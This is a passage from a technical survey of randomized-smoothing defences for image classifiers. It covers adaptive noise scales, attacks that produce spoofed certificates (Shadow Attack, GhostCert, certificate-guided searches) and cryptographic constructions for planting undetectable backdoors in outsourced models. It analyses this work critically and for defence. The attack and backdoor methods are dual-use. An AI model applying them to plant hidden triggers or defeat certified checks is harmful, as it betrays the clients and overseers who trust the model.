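| Best fixed scale at each radius | 86.61 | 57.02 | 38.20 | 19.54 | 7.32 | 4.89 | 2.15 |
| Dual, ready-made | 68.34 | 41.28 | 29.01 | 12.73 | 4.73 | 3.54 | 1.83 |
| Cascade, finetuned | 76.51 | 39.15 | 28.46 | 15.95 | 7.91 | 5.31 | 2.34 |
| Dual, finetuned | 70.53 | 45.27 | 34.15 | 17.84 | 8.83 | 6.65 | 3.14 |

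On ImageNet, with only 0.5 and 1.0 on the list of scales, it was:

| System | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed scale at each radius | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 24.0 |
| Dual, ready-made | 67.8 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 15.6 |
| Cascade, finetuned | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual, finetuned | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The paper reports its headline gains for Dual Randomized Smoothing as relative improvements over the cascade. On CIFAR-10, they are 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. The 15.6% is a rise from 39.15% to 45.27%, or about six percentage points. On ImageNet, the relative improvements are 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, or 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points.

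The cascade is ahead of Dual Randomized Smoothing at radius 0 by six points on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. At radius 2.0, it certifies 25.2% of ImageNet images, compared with 17.0% for Dual Randomized Smoothing. To certify an image at that radius, Dual Randomized Smoothing needs 97.7% of the estimator's votes to go to one scale and, separately, 97.7% of the classifier's votes at σ = 1.0 to go to the right class. The cascade needs only the classifier's vote at σ = 1.0, which it takes first. With the same networks, it therefore issues every certificate that a fixed scale of 1.0 would.

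Fixed scales do better than these comparisons suggest. On ImageNet, the finetuned Dual system is below the best fixed scale at every radius listed, for example 60.6% versus 64.4% at radius 0.5. σ = 0.5 is the best fixed scale at all four listed radii up to 1.5, so a defender could beat the Dual system there without switching scales. On CIFAR-10, the ready-made classifier at σ = 0.5 also beats the finetuned Dual system at radii 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.25.

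The finetuned Dual system does best at radii of 1.75 and above on CIFAR-10, but this may be due to the finetuning. When Sun and colleagues used only ready-made networks with the same list of scales, the system did worse than the best fixed scale at every radius in the table.

A defender who needs one particular radius can deploy the fixed scale that does best there, so comparing an adaptive system with that scale at that radius is fair. Jeong and Shin object to comparing an adaptive system with the best fixed scale at each radius, because the resulting curve combines several classifiers.

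In the cascade paper's own ImageNet results, combining the cascade with finetuning certified 72.5% of images at radius 0, compared with 30.6% for a fixed scale of 1.0. But a fixed scale of 0.25 certified 78.8% at that radius, and 61.4% at radius 0.5, where the cascade certified 44.0%. At radius 2.0, which the smaller scales can't certify with 10,000 noisy copies of each image, the cascade certified 14.1% and the fixed scale of 1.0 certified 12.6%.

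Adaptation therefore mainly helps a defender who wants small and large certificates from the same classifier. Suppose the defender needs a certified radius of 2.0 on some ImageNet images. A fixed scale of 1.0 certifies 24.0% of images at that radius but is only 56.0% accurate at radius 0. The finetuned cascade reaches 75.0% at radius 0 without losing certificates at 2.0. If the defender doesn't need radii above 1.6, a fixed scale of 0.5 is simpler and more accurate at most of the measured radii.

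The defender also has to choose the list of scales, which involves the same trade-off as choosing one scale. With ready-made networks on CIFAR-10, a list of 0.25 and 0.5 certified 48.42% of images at radius 0.5 but none at 1.75. Adding 1.0 to the list extended the certificates beyond radius 2.0 but reduced the share of images certified at radius 0.5 to 41.28%. Adding a fourth scale, 0.75, lowered certified accuracy at every measured radius. Sun and colleagues suggest that a longer list makes the best scale harder to predict and the choice of scale harder to certify.

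### Computing cost

Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 14.07 seconds with a fixed scale and 22.58 seconds with Dual Randomized Smoothing, an increase of 60%. The cascade took 20.21 seconds on average, but 42.21 seconds when it tried all three scales. Using Dual Randomized Smoothing's extra time to draw more copies at a fixed scale of 0.5 would raise the largest certifiable radius only from 1.60 to about 1.67.

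Training takes much more compute on large datasets. Sun and colleagues used about 19.5 GPU-hours for CIFAR-10, and the times they list for ImageNet add up to about 5,900. Over 90% of the ImageNet total went into certifying the training images at both scales. On CIFAR-10, using a fifth of the training images for the estimator made little difference, so a defender could probably use considerably less compute.

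### Spending part of the noise on a first look

The system of Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, first looks at a noisy copy of the image to decide which pixels matter. It produces each vote in four steps:

1. Add noise of scale σ₁ to the image.
2. From this noisy copy, compute a mask that gives every pixel a weight between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply the original image by the mask and add fresh noise, with its scale set by σ₂ and the mask.
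4. Combine both noisy views and classify the result.

Against an ℓ2 attacker, two noisy views with scales σ₁ and σ₂ together reveal as much about the image as a single view with the smaller scale

σ = 1/√(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

If both views show the same image, averaging them with suitable weights gives a single view at the total noise scale. A theorem from differential privacy shows that the guarantee stays the same even when the result of the first view determines what the system measures in the second, so the ordinary formula σΦ⁻¹(p) still applies. Lyu and colleagues divide the noise budget equally, so a total scale of 0.5 puts noise of scale 0.71 in each view.

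In their method, the mask depends on the input only through a noisy view, and the certificate accounts for the information in that view. This avoids the fault in the system of Hong and colleagues, which computes its noise settings from the input without adding noise first.

The mask helps against an attacker who can change every pixel by up to ε. Such a change has an ℓ2 length of up to ε√d over the whole image. If the mask keeps one ninth of the pixels and sets the rest to zero, the maximum length falls to a third, so the noise added in step 3 can also be a third as large for the same ℓ∞ guarantee. Lyu and colleagues expect no comparable gain against an ℓ2 attacker, because that attacker can put the entire change into the pixels that remain.

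Their first test placed each CIFAR-10 image at a random position along the edge of a larger background photograph, to make most of the pixels irrelevant. With backgrounds of 96 by 96 pixels and σ = 1.0, accuracy without an attack was 56.3%, against 33.8% for ordinary smoothing and 41.3% for the best alternative. With no background, accuracy was 49.3%, against 48.0% for ordinary smoothing. These figures come from 200 test images.

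They also tested the method on detecting whether a person's mouth was slightly open, in photographs where the mouth's position varied. At σ = 0.5, certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.004, about one brightness level, rose from 45.0% to 79.3%. On unmodified ImageNet photographs, the gain was at most 1.6 percentage points. The method therefore helps most when the task depends on a small part of the image. Certification took about 26 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 12 for ordinary smoothing.

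The defender still has to choose the total noise scale for the whole dataset. On the face photographs, accuracy without an attack fell from 97.0% at σ = 0.25 to 91.0% at σ = 1.0.

### Using other scales only for certification

*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) certifies a smoothed classifier by measuring the base classifier's votes under other noise distributions as well as the original one. The certificate then only has to hold for base classifiers that would produce all of the measured vote shares. The deployed system keeps its original noise, so its answers and accuracy don't change.

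In the earlier one-dimensional example, an interval of class −1 around zero contains just under half of the noisy copies at scale σ. A flat boundary near zero could produce the same fraction, so the ordinary certificate is tiny. But at scale 2σ, only about 26% of the copies fall in the interval, while a flat boundary near zero would still give about 50%. Measuring at 2σ as well therefore rules out the flat boundary that made the certificate so small.

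Ettedgui and colleagues prove that the loss from using only one kind of noise can be extreme. Their example uses noise spread evenly over a ball and a base classifier that gives the same answer everywhere, so no attack can succeed. In 3,072 dimensions, moving the ball by a tenth of its radius leaves an overlap of only about 0.6%. A certificate based on that noise alone can't rule out a different answer everywhere outside the original ball, so it guarantees only about 0.6% of the votes. Gaussian noise is less vulnerable because it has no outer edge, but its ordinary certificate also ignores the curvature of the boundary.

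They also looked for signs of this loss in real networks. For noise spread evenly over a ball, they prove that if the vote share rises when the noise gets slightly wider, the ordinary certificate can't be the best possible. On CIFAR-10, the share rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images. The certificates for those images could therefore be better, but the test doesn't measure by how much.

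With enough noise distributions, the certificate can come as close as desired to the smoothed classifier's true robustness. The general proof divides the space around the input into a grid and measures the votes in each cell, so the number of measurements grows exponentially with the dimension. For a CIFAR-10 image, dividing each coordinate into just two intervals produces more than 10⁹⁰⁰ cells. Ettedgui and colleagues show that far fewer measurements are enough if the defender knows something about the shape of the decision boundary, but a defender rarely knows this about a large neural network.

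## Can adversarial inputs get past smoothing in an honestly trained model?

An honestly trained model with smoothing can still return wrong answers on altered inputs, even if all its certificates are valid, because an attacker can change an input by more than its certified radius. If the change is carefully chosen, the altered input can also receive a large certified radius for its wrong label while looking much the same to a person.

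### Three outcomes of an attack

Suppose a smoothed classifier labels a photograph "cat" with a certified radius of 0.6. An attack could have three outcomes:

- The attacker breaks the certificate by finding an image within 0.6 of the photograph that gets another label. The theorem rules this out if σ is the same for both images, except for the small probability α that sampling overstated the radius.
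- The attacker moves the photograph further than 0.6 and gets another label. The certificate doesn't cover such images, so it remains valid.
- The attacker moves the photograph to a point where "dog" wins by a wide margin, and the altered image gets a spoofed certificate for "dog", which is also valid.

A spoofed certificate requires a larger change to the image than a wrong label alone. If the original image is correctly labelled "cat" with a certified radius of 0.6, every image within 0.6 of it also gets the label "cat". If the altered image is labelled "dog" with a certified radius of 0.5, every image within 0.5 of it gets the label "dog". No image can get both labels, so the two images must be at least 1.1 apart. In general, an attacker who starts from a correctly labelled image with certified radius R has to move it by at least R + R′ to get a spoofed certificate of radius R′.

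### Large changes that are hard to see

The Shadow Attack, introduced in *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020), can cover this distance with smooth changes, which can be large in ℓ2 distance but hard to see. For example, brightening every colour value of a 224 by 224 photograph by 8.7 levels out of 255 moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 13, far beyond the sampling ceiling at any of the usual scales.

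Smoothing adds independent noise to each pixel, which does little to hide a smooth change. At σ = 0.5, the noise in one colour value has a standard deviation of 128 levels. This falls to 8 levels when the noise is averaged over a block of 16 by 16 pixels, and to about half a level over the whole photograph, while a uniform change of 8.7 levels stays at 8.7. A network that recognises objects through heavy noise probably relies on such averages and so also responds to smooth changes.

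The attack looks for a change δ that maximises

S(δ) − λ₁TV(δ) − λ₂C(δ) − λ₃D(δ).

S measures how strongly the network favours a chosen wrong class, averaged over noisy copies of the altered image (400 in the main tests). Averaging pushes the whole cloud of copies into the wrong class, so the attack produces certificates as well as errors. TV penalises differences between neighbouring pixels of δ, C penalises large overall shifts in each colour channel, and D penalises changes that differ between red, green and blue. The weights λ set the balance between these terms, and the ℓ2 length of δ has no fixed limit. The attacker repeats the search for different wrong classes and keeps the best result.

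Ghiasi and colleagues attacked networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained for smoothing. The attack found an adversarial example for every image on which the smoothed classifier did not abstain. A version that could only lighten or darken pixels, without changing their colour balance, succeeded on 98.5%. The table below gives the mean certified radii, each followed by the standard deviation across images. The last column shows how much larger or smaller the spoofed mean was.

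| Dataset | σ | Clean images | Spoofed certificates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 ± 0.06 | 0.22 ± 0.005 | +57% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 ± 0.11 | 0.35 ± 0.06 | +17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 ± 0.23 | 0.65 ± 0.14 | +38% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.78 ± 0.56 | 0.85 ± 0.44 | +9% |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 ± 0.11 | 0.31 ± 0.11 | +3% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 ± 0.22 | 0.38 ± 0.19 | −38% |
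| ImageNet | 1.0 | 1.04 ± 0.52 | 0.64 ± 0.32 | −38% |

On CIFAR-10, the spoofed certificates were larger than the clean ones at every scale. The paper's text makes the same claim in general, but on ImageNet the spoofed radii were almost 40% smaller than the clean ones at σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0. A larger scale seems to have helped there, though part of the gap may exist because the attack tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes on ImageNet to save computation. Trying more could only have increased the spoofed radii.

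The radii at σ = 0.12 are also less informative than they look. The spoofed radii hardly vary, which suggests that most had reached the sampling ceiling. A ceiling of 0.22 at this scale corresponds to only about 200 noisy copies per image. With 100,000 copies, Mohapatra and colleagues measured a mean radius of 0.34 for correctly classified images at the same scale. More copies would probably have raised the radii in both columns and could have changed the gap between them.

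A defender could try to detect spoofed certificates on ImageNet by their smaller radii. At σ = 1.0, rejecting every radius below 0.64 would catch about half of them. If the radii are roughly normally distributed, it would also reject about a fifth of the clean images. An attacker who knew the threshold could keep only the altered images whose radii exceed it.

Stronger training didn't solve the problem either. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked a CIFAR-10 network that Salman and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples made for the smoothed classifier. At σ = 0.5, its mean radius on clean images was 0.60, up from 0.47, but the spoofed radius was still larger, at 0.65. The attack also worked on CROWN-IBP, a defence that doesn't rely on random noise and instead calculates its guarantee by passing bounds through the network's layers. With a limit of 8 levels per pixel, its smaller networks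 certified a correct label for 28% of clean images on average and a wrong label for 33% of attacked ones.

Ghiasi and colleagues stress that the spoofed certificates are "technically correct". They present their attack as a warning against treating a certificate as evidence that the label is right.

### Spoofing with shorter changes

*Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2025) obtained spoofed certificates with much shorter changes. Its attack, GhostCert, divides the photograph into objects and regions, finds the five that matter most to the network's decision, and changes only those. It fixes the ℓ2 length of the change in advance, at 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10.

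In two examples, photographs with certified radii of 0.40 and 0.58 both received spoofed radii of 1.23 after changes of length 4 and 6. Shadow Attack changed the same photographs by about 13 and obtained radii of 1.14 and 1.23. At σ = 0.5, 1.23 is the largest radius that the 1,000 noisy copies used here can certify, so every copy probably received the same wrong label whenever the radius was 1.23.

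The main tests used 100 correctly classified ImageNet photographs for each network and scale. Vo and colleagues attacked a single network and an ensemble of three at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. They also attacked DensePure, which removes noise with a diffusion model, at σ = 0.25 and 0.5. When any wrong label counted, GhostCert succeeded on almost all photographs against the ensemble at σ = 0.25, compared with about 40% for Shadow Attack. Against DensePure at the same scale, GhostCert succeeded on 30% to 100%, depending on the length of the change.

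These success rates may overstate how often the attack produced a spoofed certificate. Under the definition in the paper's appendix, an attack succeeds whenever the system doesn't certify the original label, even if it abstains. When GhostCert targeted a particular wrong label on the single network at σ = 0.5, the system abstained on 84% of photographs after changes of length 2, and on 45% after changes of length 10.

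For attacks with a chosen target, Vo and colleagues count only certificates for that target, which is a better measure of spoofing. By this measure, GhostCert succeeded on over 80% of photographs against the ensemble at σ = 0.25. It still succeeded at larger scales, but less often. In a smaller test of 20 photographs at σ = 0.5, it succeeded on 30% with changes of length 10 and on none with changes of length 2. At σ = 1.0, the ensemble's spoofed radii were smaller on average than its clean radii for every attack tried.

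The evidence that people don't notice the changes is weaker. Online workers judged GhostCert's images more natural than Shadow Attack's 58% to 74% of the time, depending on the length of the change. This doesn't show that people can't tell GhostCert's images from the original photographs.

### Using certificates to find smaller changes

An attacker who wants a wrong label with as small a change as possible can use the certificates as a guide. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, assume that the attacker knows the network and σ, and can therefore calculate a certificate for any image. They also require the altered image to have a certified radius above zero, since an abstention might prompt someone to inspect it. In outline, the attack works like this:

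1. The certificate at the original image rules out a label change within its radius, so the attacker takes a slightly longer step, in the direction that most reduces the winning class's lead.
2. The attacker repeats this from each new image, skipping everything that earlier certificates rule out, until the label changes.
3. The altered image now has a certificate for its wrong label. Any move shorter than that radius keeps the wrong label, so the attacker moves back towards the original by slightly less than the radius, and repeats.

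For example, if the altered image is 2.0 from the original and has a spoofed radius of 0.5, the attacker can move it 0.48 back toward the original and be sure that the remaining change of 1.52 still gives the wrong label.

Cullen and colleagues compared this attack with others, including PGD, a standard method that uses the network's gradients but not certificates. The last two columns show how far the median successful change exceeded the image's certified radius.

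| Dataset | σ | Success, with certificates | Success, PGD | Median change, with certificates | Median change, PGD | Excess, with certificates | Excess, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 90% | 91% | 2.02 | 2.17 | 82% | 96% |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 97% | 99% | 2.23 | 2.62 | 90% | 123% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91% | 92% | 0.83 | 0.92 | 56% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 96% | 99% | 1.26 | 1.46 | 56% | 77% |
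| ImageNet | 0.5 | 63% | 82% | 1.14 | 2.05 | 127% | 211% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 52% | 91% | 1.43 | 3.42 | 157% | 188% |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the two attacks succeeded about equally often, and using certificates made the median change 7% to 15% smaller. The reduction was much larger on ImageNet, but the medians cover only successful attacks. The attack that uses certificates failed on more ImageNet photographs, so its median may include fewer of the difficult ones. It was also faster, taking 4.5 seconds per photograph at σ = 0.5, compared with 51 seconds for the other attack.

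The changes are visually small. On a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, an attacker who spreads an ℓ2 change of 1.14 evenly alters each colour value by less than one brightness level.

When σ was raised from 0.5 to 1.0, the attacker had to make larger changes to the images, by about 50% on CIFAR-10, 25% on ImageNet and 10% on MNIST, but PGD didn't fail more often. The comparison also favors σ = 1.0 because it excludes images that the smoothed classifier already gets wrong at that scale without an attack.

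Cullen and colleagues had expected a larger σ to make attacks easier, because heavier smoothing gives the attacker smoother gradients to follow. However, relative to the certified radius, the attacks' changes to the input stayed the same size or grew as σ rose. The researchers suggest that the certificates become looser at larger σ, which would offset the attacker's advantage.

Successful attacks also limit how much larger the certified radius could be. The distance to the nearest input that changes the label is between the certified radius and the distance to the attack. For half of the successfully attacked CIFAR-10 images, it is at most 56% larger than the certified radius.

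Another test used CIFAR-10 networks trained with MACER, a method for increasing certified radii. PGD succeeded on at least 95% of images at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. But the certified radii were implausibly small for such a method, about 0.03 at σ = 0.25, so the test is weak evidence about MACER itself.

### Should a defender keep certificates secret?

Cullen and colleagues recommend keeping certificates confidential and releasing only the predicted class. Hiding only the radius wouldn't be enough, because anyone who knows the vote shares and σ can calculate it. In some tests, even an estimate of σ that was 50% too high helped the attack.

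Hiding the certificates and vote shares offers no protection against an attacker who has the network, since the attacker can calculate them. It makes the search harder for an attacker without the network, but that attacker could train a substitute and attack that instead. The PGD results also suggest that the certificates themselves give an attacker only a modest advantage on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The defender need not lose much by hiding them, because the system can still check the radius internally and send inputs with small radii to a person.

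### Do certificates provide security?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that certificates may currently offer more "security theater" than security. Their central point is that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest change of label, whether or not the current label is right. Researchers can discard certificates for wrong answers because they know the true labels, but a deployed system can't. They conclude that a certificate gives no information about whether someone has tampered with the input, and that only a missing certificate is a reliable signal.

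The paper also raises a concern about how people will understand the word "guarantee". A company that believes its model is certifiably robust may see no need for other protection, even though an attacker could rotate the image or use a different kind of change. The concern is reasonable, but the paper offers no study of how users of certified systems interpret certificates. The observational studies it cites are about differential privacy.

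Cullen and colleagues consider two replies. The first is that partial protection is still better than none, but they argue that it can leave a system worse off if it leads people to neglect other defences. The second is that certificates are still a research tool for specialists, who understand the limits. They answer that specialists also need those limits spelled out, and that others in an organisation may rely on the certificates without understanding them.

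A stronger reply is that a certificate covers a stated threat model. An attack shorter than the received input's certified radius can't have changed the answer. Cullen and colleagues accept this, but point out that the answer may still be wrong and the input may still have been altered. Their claim that only a missing certificate is informative is too strong, because the defender mainly needs to know whether tampering changed the answer, and the certificate rules that out for every attack within that radius.

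The reply depends on the limit being realistic. Shadow Attack moves an ImageNet photograph by an ℓ2 distance of about 13, so a defender who expects such changes has to certify against them another way. *Position* itself recommends developing certificates for other kinds of change. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists extensions of smoothing that certify against rotations, translations and more general changes to an image's content. These methods can cover a large ℓ2 change, such as a rotation by a few degrees, but only if it belongs to the family of changes the defender chose to certify against.

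### Would a larger scale stop these attacks?

Each attack worked on at least some images at every scale tested. The scales ranged from 0.12 to 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.25 to 1.0 on ImageNet, which includes most of the values defenders use. But only three or four scales were tested per dataset, and no theorem extends the results to the scales in between.

Each attack also targeted a single scale. None of the experiments tested whether one altered image could fool the classifier at every scale, so changing σ after the attack might still restore the right label. The test with a wrong estimate of σ suggests that an attacker doesn't need its exact value, but the estimate was off by only half.

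Raising σ can protect against small perturbations, though it usually lowers accuracy. Sun and colleagues certified 24% of ImageNet images at radius 2.0 with a fixed σ of 1.0. No attack, including GhostCert, can change the answer on those images with a perturbation shorter than 2.

No practical scale would cover the longer changes. With 100,000 noisy copies, certifying a radius of 13 requires a σ of at least 3.4, more than three times the largest scale in these tests. Even if a network could classify images accurately with that much noise, a radius that large could include images that really belong to another class. Tramèr and colleagues illustrated this problem with the goldfinch and the pineapple.

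If there were no limit on how much an attacker could change an image, they could replace it with one from another class. This would work at every smoothing scale unless the classifier gave every image the same label. Shadow Attack matters because its changes are large in ℓ2 distance but still hard to see. This is evidence that ℓ2 distance is a poor measure of what people notice, and choosing a different σ doesn't change that.

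## Can a planted backdoor survive smoothing at every usable scale?

In at least one kind of network, a dishonest builder can plant a backdoor that no smoothing scale removes without also ruining the model. The attacks described so far instead exploit weaknesses that honest training leaves in a model.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays a company to train a model for judging loan applications. The bank can check the model's accuracy on applications it has kept back, but the company has planted a backdoor. For any application, the company can use a secret key to find a slight change, called the trigger, that makes the model approve it. The company sells this service to applicants.

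"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that clients who outsource training can't count on finding a planted backdoor. In the strongest version of the result, even someone with all the weights and the training data would need an infeasible amount of computation to tell the backdoored network from an honestly trained one. The paper therefore considers defences that don't depend on detection, including randomized smoothing.

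### A guarantee for an untrusted model

Their smoothed model averages numbers instead of counting votes. The base model h returns a number between −1 and 1, whose sign gives the class, and h̃(x) is the average of h(x + ε) over Gaussian noise ε of scale σ. The theorem has two parts:

1. For any h, |h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ)‖x − y‖.
2. The average error of h̃ is at most the average error of h plus 2Lσ√d.

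"Error" means the absolute difference from the true answer. The second part assumes that the true answer changes by at most L per unit of distance and that inputs are spread uniformly over some region.

For the first part, the noisy copies of x and y form two Gaussian clouds whose centres are a distance r apart. Where the clouds overlap, both averages use the same values of h. Since h stays between −1 and 1, the averages can differ by at most the total area between the two densities, 4Φ(r/2σ) − 2. This is never more than 0.80r/σ, so the theorem's constant, e√2 ≈ 3.84, is almost five times larger than necessary. The printed proof drops a cross term when it expands a squared distance, but the overlap argument proves the bound without that step.

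This argument depends only on the noise and the range of h, so it holds even if the builder chose h maliciously. The ordinary certificate σΦ⁻¹(p) also holds for any such h, and its radius is much larger. When every noisy copy gets the same answer, the bound with the constant 3.84 guarantees the class only within 0.26σ, while the ordinary formula with 100,000 copies certifies 3.81σ.

The second part bounds the accuracy lost to smoothing. The model's output at a noisy copy x + t can differ from the truth at x for two reasons: the model may be wrong at x + t, or the truth may have changed between x and x + t. On average, the first contributes at most the error of h. The second contributes at most L times the length of the noise, and that length averages at most σ√d. The factor of 2 allows for noise that moves a point across the edge of the region.

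That edge causes a problem because the proof sets the truth to zero outside the region but still requires it to change by at most L per unit of distance across the edge. In high dimensions, almost every point of a solid region lies close to its edge. A random point among all possible CIFAR-10-sized images is typically about 0.0001 from the nearest face of the cube they fill. A truth that meets the limit on change would therefore be close to zero nearly everywhere.

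A small repair avoids this. If the true function extends beyond the region with the same L, the error of h̃ is at most the error of h *on noisy inputs* plus Lσ√d. But a builder can make h accurate on clean inputs and useless on noisy ones, so the accuracy that the client first measured no longer guarantees that h̃ is accurate. Goldwasser and colleagues also say that a similar theorem holds for inputs made of bits, with random bit flips as the noise, which always produce another possible input.

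Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the client can measure the accuracy of h̃ on labelled inputs. This test will show whether σ is too large or the model fails on noisy inputs. The number of noisy copies needed doesn't grow with d, and about 152,000 are enough to estimate h̃(x) to within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence. But the test measures average accuracy, so it can miss failures on a few inputs, which may be all a builder cares about.

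### The worked example

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a model whose average error is at most ε and a truth with L ≤ d^(−3/4). They set σ = εd^(1/4). The added error is then

2 × d^(−3/4) × εd^(1/4) × d^(1/2) = 2ε,

so the smoothed model's error is at most 3ε. By the first part, its output changes by no more than 1/4 when the input moves by up to εd^(1/4)/15.4.

For ε = 0.1, this radius is 0.05 on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.13 on a 224 by 224 photograph. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that changing the output drastically takes a number of bit flips proportional to √d, but the constant is tiny. Flipping one bit between 0 and 1 moves the input by 1.0, so with ε = 0.1 the guarantee covers one flip only when the input has more than 500 million bits. Replacing 3.84 with 0.80 lowers that threshold to about a million bits.

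The condition on L is also too strict for images. Two images with pixel values from 0 to 1 are at most √d apart in ℓ2 distance, so a ground-truth function with L = d^(−3/4) could change by at most d^(−1/4), or 0.13 for CIFAR-10. It must change by 2 to go from −1 for one class to +1 for the other, which requires L to be at least 2/√d. The theorem's limit on the added error is then at least 4σ. Since a model that always returns 0 has an error of at most 1, the limit is not useful once σ reaches 0.25. Real networks can do better than this worst case, as the CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5 show, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

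### Who chooses last?

A defender who knows an upper limit on the trigger's length can choose σ well above it, and the first part of the theorem then guarantees that the trigger can't change the output much. But a builder who knows σ can plant a backdoor with a longer trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues describe this as a back-and-forth contest and warn that smoothing gives no absolute immunity.

The defender can't easily keep σ secret, because the builder usually needs it to train the base classifier. With a denoiser, the defender could choose σ after delivery, but the builder can still estimate the largest σ that leaves acceptable accuracy. If the trigger survives smoothing at that σ, the backdoor works even though the builder doesn't know the exact value.

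For models without a backdoor, the expected attack already sets the lower limit on σ. When the model's builder has planted a backdoor, the builder can also respond to the defender's choice of σ, and is limited only by how long a trigger can be before someone notices it. Goldwasser and colleagues expect defenders to catch long changes by other means, but Shadow Attack showed that a change of length 13 can be hard to see in a photograph.

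The length alone doesn't decide the outcome, though. Their two main constructions react to noise in opposite ways.

### A trigger that noise destroys

The first construction can plant a backdoor in any model by using a digital signature. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature for a given message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The backdoored model treats each input as a message w, one bit y for the answer the attacker wants, and n bits that may be a signature. If those n bits are a valid signature of w and y, the model returns y. Otherwise it returns the honest model's answer.

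Nobody without the secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the two models differ. Seeing other people's triggered inputs doesn't help, because each signature is valid only for its own message. But someone who reads the model's code may notice the signature check, so this backdoor is undetectable only to people who can do no more than submit inputs and see outputs.

The trigger changes at most n + 1 bits, so with n = 2,048 its length can reach 45, far beyond any practical certified radius. Much smaller noise still breaks the trigger, because changing one bit of the message or the signature makes the signature check fail.

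Suppose a black-and-white image has 3,072 values of either −0.5 or 0.5, and the model reads the sign of each as a bit. The probability that noise leaves every sign unchanged is:

| σ | Probability that one sign flips | Probability that the signature stays valid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.00003% | 99.9% |
| 0.15 | 0.04% | 27% |
| 0.20 | 0.6% | 0.0000005% |
| 0.25 | 2.3% | practically zero |

Once σ reaches about 0.14, the backdoor no longer determines the majority vote over noisy copies of the input. At σ = 0.25, those copies almost never contain a valid signature, even though the smoothed model's certified radius is far smaller than the trigger's length.

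A builder who expects noise can store the signature redundantly. Goldwasser and colleagues state that a slight modification using error-correcting codes would let the backdoor survive noise much smaller than the trigger, but they don't give the construction or a proof.

A rough calculation gives the length such a trigger would need. Suppose the signature has 512 bits and the builder writes each bit along a separate direction, shifting the input by 4σ one way for a 1 and the other way for a 0. About 98% of noisy copies would preserve all 512 bits, and the trigger's total length would be 4σ√512, or about 90σ. The best possible code could reduce this to about 27σ, the information-theoretic limit for Gaussian noise. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 photograph, the change would alter each colour value by 4 to 15 brightness levels at σ = 0.25 and by 17 to 59 levels at σ = 1.0.

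Noise also changes the message, so protecting the signature isn't enough. The builder could sign a coarse summary of the image, such as the average brightness of large blocks, which noise hardly affects. But two images with the same summary would then share a valid signature, which makes triggers easier to reuse.

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues hide a backdoor even from someone who can read the network's code. They assume that the builder obfuscates the network, rewriting it so that it behaves the same but its workings are unreadable, as a company might do to protect trade secrets. Their basic trigger changes only the least significant bits of the input. Smoothing should easily overwrite such a trigger, because noise at σ = 0.25 has a standard deviation of 64 brightness levels. But Kalavasis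 and colleagues say a builder can modify their attacks to withstand proposed defences.

### A trigger that flips every noisy copy

The second construction applies to random Fourier features, a method that turns an input into many random waves and learns how to combine them. The network returns the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)),

where each gᵢ is a vector of independent Gaussian numbers, each bᵢ is a random phase, and training chooses only the weights wᵢ.

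To plant the backdoor, the builder picks a secret vector v and draws every gᵢ so that gᵢ·v is extremely close to a whole number plus one half. Adding v to the input shifts every cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses its sign. The sum therefore changes sign, and the predicted class changes with it. The altered vectors still look like ordinary Gaussian ones, because telling them apart means solving Continuous Learning With Errors, which is at least as hard as lattice problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible.

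The reversal doesn't depend on the input. It works equally well at a noisy copy x + ε, except in the rare cases where the sum is almost zero. Averaging over the noise therefore gives

h̃(x + v) ≈ −h̃(x).

The scale σ doesn't appear in this equation, so whatever σ the defender chooses, the triggered input gets the opposite class with the same vote share as the original. It also gets a spoofed certificate of the same size as the original's.

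Goldwasser and colleagues don't state what this implies for the vote share, but a limit follows from the ordinary certificate. Assume that there are two classes and that one fixed shift of length η reverses the base classifier's answer on practically every noisy copy. Let R be the certified radius of a clean input. The triggered input has the same radius for the opposite class, and since the two certified balls can't overlap, η must be at least 2R. With R = σΦ⁻¹(p), the clean vote share satisfies

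p ≤ Φ(η/2σ).

| σ | Largest clean vote share, η = 2 | Largest clean vote share, η = 7.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.7% | almost 100% |
| 1 | 84% | 99.99% |
| 2 | 69% | 97% |
| 4 | 60% | 83% |

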